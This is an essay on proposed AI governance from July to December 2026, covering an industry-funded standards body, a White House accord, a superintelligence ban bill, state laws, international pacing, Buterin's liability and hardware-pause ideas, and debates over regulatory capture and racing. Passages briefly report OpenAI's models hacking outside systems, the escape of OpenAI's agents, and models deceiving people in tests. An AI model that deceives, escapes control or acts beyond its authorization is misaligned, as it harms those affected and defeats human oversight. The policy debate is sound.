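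A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good model to more computing power and investment. But in late November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

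Both findings can be right. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, and AI helps most with tasks that have clear instructions and checkable answers. Together, the findings support Amodei's claim about his own company but not his claim that the whole industry has sped up drastically.

The doubling would matter a great deal if it spread to dangerous skills. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, a government that waits a year faces models that can handle tasks about four times as long. If the doubling time halved, the tasks could be about 18 times as long.

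When progress is faster, each month of delay also postpones more cures and useful products. But AI has sped up relative to the people who have to respond to it. AI can speed up some safety research, but when a laboratory works twice as fast, hospitals do not install updates twice as fast and legislators do not write laws any sooner. California's governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models would now improve as much on well-specified tasks in a year as they used to in two.

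## July to December 2026: who should have the power to restrain AI

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took two Anthropic models off the market by letter, without publishing a standard that the models had failed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Over the next five months company heads, legislators and campaigners proposed other ways to restrain developers. The table compares their plans with two 2025 ideas from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

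| Institution | Who decides | Who pays | What it can compel | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | A mostly independent board, under federal oversight | Mostly AI companies | Nothing at first, later a test before US release | It comes to depend on the companies it tests |
| White House accord | Each company and the auditors it hires | The companies | Nothing | A company ignores it or picks a lenient auditor |
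| Sanders–Casar ban | A new federal department | Taxpayers | A pause, approval before release, prison terms | It covers too much, or a president misuses it |
| State laws | Developers write safety plans, states enforce them | Companies and states | Disclosure, incident reports, fines | Plans are weak, or Washington overrides the states |
| International agreement | The United States, China and perhaps others | Governments | Whatever each government enforces at home | A country cheats or withdraws |
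| Liability | Courts, after harm | Whoever the court finds responsible | Compensation | The damage exceeds what the defendant owns |
| Hardware pause | Three international bodies | Probably chip buyers | A halt to most large-scale computing | The bodies collude, or chips without the lock spread |

### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July as *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers at their expense, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI version would work in stages:

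1. The body picks a set of benchmarks. Any developer whose model scores high enough becomes a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its weights.
2. These developers voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, the government makes them compulsory, and a model has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
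4. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis chose a capability threshold, which could cover an efficient model such as Kimi K2 that the American and European compute thresholds missed. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models on the questions.

A levy on AI developers would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, the funding that the government has not. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, more than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thought CAISI needed.

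Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. Hassabis's body would be weaker at first, with neither power. Giving it the power to block a model could lead to a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power unsupervised. A federal agency would therefore probably need to make the final decision on AI models too, and the president would appoint its leaders.

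Axios reported that Hassabis wanted independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, to hold most of the board seats, and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies would then help design their own supervisor. Hassabis also wanted developers to advise on the first tests. This is sensible because they know the models best, but it gives them an early chance to steer the tests away from their own weak points.

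### The White House accord

President Trump chose a lighter arrangement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September he hosted the heads of the main AI companies and announced an agreement he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord's title does not refer to AI far beyond human ability.

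Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight among the four layers of control the companies promised. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

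An outside audit is more than California requires, since legislators dropped SB 1047's yearly audit when they wrote SB 53. But California can fine a company that breaks its own safety plan, while the accord carries no fines. At most, the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

Basu reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. If it does, the details settled this winter will matter much more.

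### A federal ban and milder bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and published the text 20 days later. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The bill's two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

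The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

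Someone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The definition of superintelligence is a serious problem. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By late 2026 the best models matched skilled people at mathematics, programming and much else, so a court might decide that the permanent ban covered products already on sale. Stan describes the bill's test as beating people in most domains or tasks, which is a higher threshold but still hard to measure. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including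 the ability to deceive people, which current models sometimes do in tests.

The end of the pause would depend on politics as well as safety, because a president or Congress that failed to staff the department would keep the pause in force. Accelerationists would worry that the department might never finish its rules, while safety advocates could welcome the fact that government delay no longer helped developers. But the president would choose the head of the department, so the bill would give much more power to a presidency that had just restricted Anthropic without explaining its standard.

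Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Even some safety groups were reluctant to support it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

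Other bills would rely on testing. A 2025 Senate bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to congress.wiki. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and provide for independent verification organisations. This combination of a public testing centre and outside checkers is similar to what Hassabis wanted.

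### State laws and an international agreement

State laws had a great advantage over all these federal plans in the autumn of 2026 because legislatures had already passed them, but their own sponsors thought they were too slow. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 September that coordinated pacing was "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, asked the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once and to let third parties verify it.

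The sponsors insisted that their framework would not replace laws. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act and wanted the companies to fill the gap. This was awkward for people who had spent years arguing that voluntary promises were not enough, especially since the framework has no penalties. But the sponsors' own laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. They give a state no power to order a slowdown, so the sponsors could only ask for one.

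No state can bind China either. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", and the Sanders–Casar bill would make a worldwide ban on superintelligence an aim of American foreign policy. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. But in the same week that he received President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported.

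Rivals have accepted inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors could count AI chips as they counted missiles, and could measure a data centre's electricity use, but a better algorithm would be much harder to detect.

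The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that the halt it proposes would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and some governments might find new ways to abuse their power. The institute accepts these drawbacks because it thinks a race to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could weigh the same drawbacks and reject the halt.

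### Buterin's liability rules and hardware pause

Buterin first described d/acc in 2023 as a way to favour defensive technology, but he did not say what should happen if defences came too late. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he suggested two kinds of rule that do not require an agency to judge individual models.

Buterin would start with liability. He preferred to put much of it on users, because they decide what an AI system does, and he thought this would push the industry towards tools that people control. He also considered making people liable if an AI took over equipment they owned and used it in a catastrophe. That would give every company a reason to secure its servers, but it would also make some hacking victims pay for what the hacker did next, even if they had taken reasonable care. And like Sacks's argument from product liability, it fails for damage so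 large that nobody could pay.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would add a "soft pause" button to industrial-scale AI hardware. Each machine would contain a trusted chip and stop working unless it received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one company and spare its competitor. Lutnick's June letter shows why that feature is attractive.

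Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. If a developer's computing power fell by the same percentage, a training run that normally took three months would take two and a half years after a 90% cut, and 25 years after a 99% cut. The pause would therefore stop frontier training without anyone having to define a frontier model.

Pressing the all-or-nothing button would also interrupt useful work in data centres, from medical research to customer service. Governments would have to install the system years before they needed it, since chips already in use lack the lock. China would also have to put it in its own chips. The all-or-nothing design protects companies from favouritism, but the three bodies might hesitate to press the button because it would hurt everybody.

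### Baptists, bootleggers and Anthropic

Accelerationists expect the largest AI companies to control whichever institution governments choose. Economists call this regulatory capture. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle added a version of the theory in 1983, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money because the legal shops were closed.

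Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and his bootleggers were company heads who would profit from a government-approved cartel that protected them from startups and open models. He also counted people who earn a living by warning about AI as bootleggers. He predicted that the bootleggers would win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

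The charge was plausible at the time, because a month earlier Sam Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license powerful models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A company that wanted a licensed cartel would probably not have argued against licensing once lawmakers were listening.

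Anthropic then became the main target because it kept supporting laws. Sacks accused it of regulatory capture in October 2025, and in 2026 he used the same argument against licensing, limits on open weights and a joint slowdown. By September 2026, some of the attacks had become much cruder. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Andreessen's complaint had changed less, and in June he was still warning in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) that regulation and policy choices were among the biggest barriers to progress.

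In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander offers the fullest reply. He first points to experts who have nothing to gain. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning for AI safety. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not worried, but Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

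Alexander overstates Hinton's independence, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton gave up that job to speak freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Their resignations make it less likely that they invented a danger to enrich their employers.

His other evidence is the timing of Amodei's concerns. In October 2013, Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried that an arms race would push safety aside and hoped to persuade companies to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. The adviser later recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept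 asking how the company would raise money and win.

This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. It is weaker evidence against Yandle's theory, in which the Baptists are also sincere. A person can sincerely fear AI and still find it easiest to support the rule that suits their own company. It is therefore useful to check which companies each rule exempts, who writes the standards, and whether the rule would ever stop the company that asked for it. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open models counts in his favour, since a ban would have protected Anthropic from cheaper competitors. A standards body that its largest members helped to design would need closer scrutiny.

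### Money on both sides

Johnston tried to find out who was behind the September attacks on safety advocates. He collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR, the research group that evaluates Anthropic's models. All nine spiked after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown.

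Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups, including Leading the Future and the Alliance for the Future, which does not disclose its donors. Other vocal critics had no known industry ties, and some were on the left. Coxon's resignation was big news and would have provoked critics anyway, so the sudden rise in activity does not prove coordination. Johnston also chose the search terms himself, and he concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the case for AI safety too.

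The known sums support that concession. Leading the Future started with over $100 million, but Anthropic and two of its early investors have paid for much of the work on the other side. OpenAI does not fit neatly on either side, because the company endorsed the July letter on pacing while its president helped fund a committee that opposes most AI rules. The funding therefore supports both conclusions and can't settle the argument.

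### Whether to trust the laboratories

Amodei's plan for a slowdown starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doubts that the evaluators would restrain anyone. He argues that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can punish the banks. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

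Karpf's argument is partly about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much will probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. Government evaluators would still face this problem, since ordinary federal salaries stop at about half of Anthropic's entry-level figure. However, they would have legal backing for a finding that the company disliked.

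Karpf also cites a critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and can examine Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows it. METR did show some independence in October, when it called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But it could not make Anthropic publish the evidence that the company had removed, or do anything about the problem it had found.

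After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The White House accord has no equivalent yet. Regulators could come close to one by choosing the evaluator and charging the company for the work, so that the evaluator would not lose its next contract over a harsh report.

A good reason for such rules emerged on the day OpenAI signed the accord. Basu described a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. The people who gave the warnings knew more than any regulator but had no power to stop the work.

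Distrust of Anthropic became a public campaign on 18 November, shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promises to pause on its own. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

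Anthropic can reply that if it had promised to stop alone, companies that take fewer precautions would have taken the lead. That may be true, but it means that outsiders should not count on any laboratory's promise once keeping it puts the laboratory at a disadvantage. The breadth of the list is also less useful than it looks, because accelerationists and safety researchers could agree that Anthropic had failed to live up to its own warnings while wanting opposite remedies.

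### Building dangerous AI first

Anthropic's defenders often also argue that careful people should reach the most powerful AI before careless people do. Alexander defended a version of this argument in an autumn essay, *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy in which people who think their AI company is endangering the world leave it and warn the public.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to what Alexander calls plan C. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would race to widen their lead, then pause together when AI was about to become extremely dangerous. They would use that lead to make one system safe, and release it just before a less careful company caught up.

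Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the nationalist argument that America must win the race because Americans are the good guys. He uses an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that honest debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Racing to build a dangerous AI is like violence in that respect, because Chinese developers who believed they were the responsible ones could justify the same plan. If everyone followed it, the world would get the race they all claimed to fear.

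In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that Buterin had skipped his first two choices. Alexander's first choice is for governments and companies to agree on a pause together, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on one among themselves. He accepts that they might fail to agree. He disagrees with Buterin about what to do in that case, because he does not think people who tried and failed to get a fair agreement must then let the least careful company win.

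The economist Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) points out that monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

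Suppose a careful company would build a dangerous model in 24 months and a careless one would follow three months later. If the careful company races, it gets there in 18 months, but the careless one learns from its products and arrives after 24. The careful company then has six months to make its model safe instead of three, but everyone else has three fewer months to prepare for the careless company's model. The plan also depends on a profitable company stopping just when its product is most valuable.

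In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He adds that the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, because Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to narrow it further. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one company stops work on new capabilities, moves those staff to safety and existing products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would lose some but not all of its lead, and would learn whether its competitors meant what they had said about slowing down. Being able to start again makes Alexander's objection that a careless rival would take over much weaker. Irving warns that the condition may still be hard to apply,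 because the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether others were really stopping.

### What voters asked for

Americans wanted more caution in the autumn of 2026, though not necessarily for the same reasons as Amodei or Buterin. An October AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research, which found that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon resigned than it had in the past year. Because the rise was so sudden, it may not last.

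In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races beyond some local contests and ballot measures. Even so, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the groups that favoured safety rules did well, which should make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money.

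None of this shows which institution Congress should create, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could support the accord, Hassabis's standards body or a ban with prison terms. Older polling suggests many people would distrust all three. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. The survey predates the export controls on Anthropic and the escape of OpenAI's agents, either of which could have changed people's minds.

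The new Congress meets in January 2027. Transformer wrote that a strong AI law had become much more likely, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
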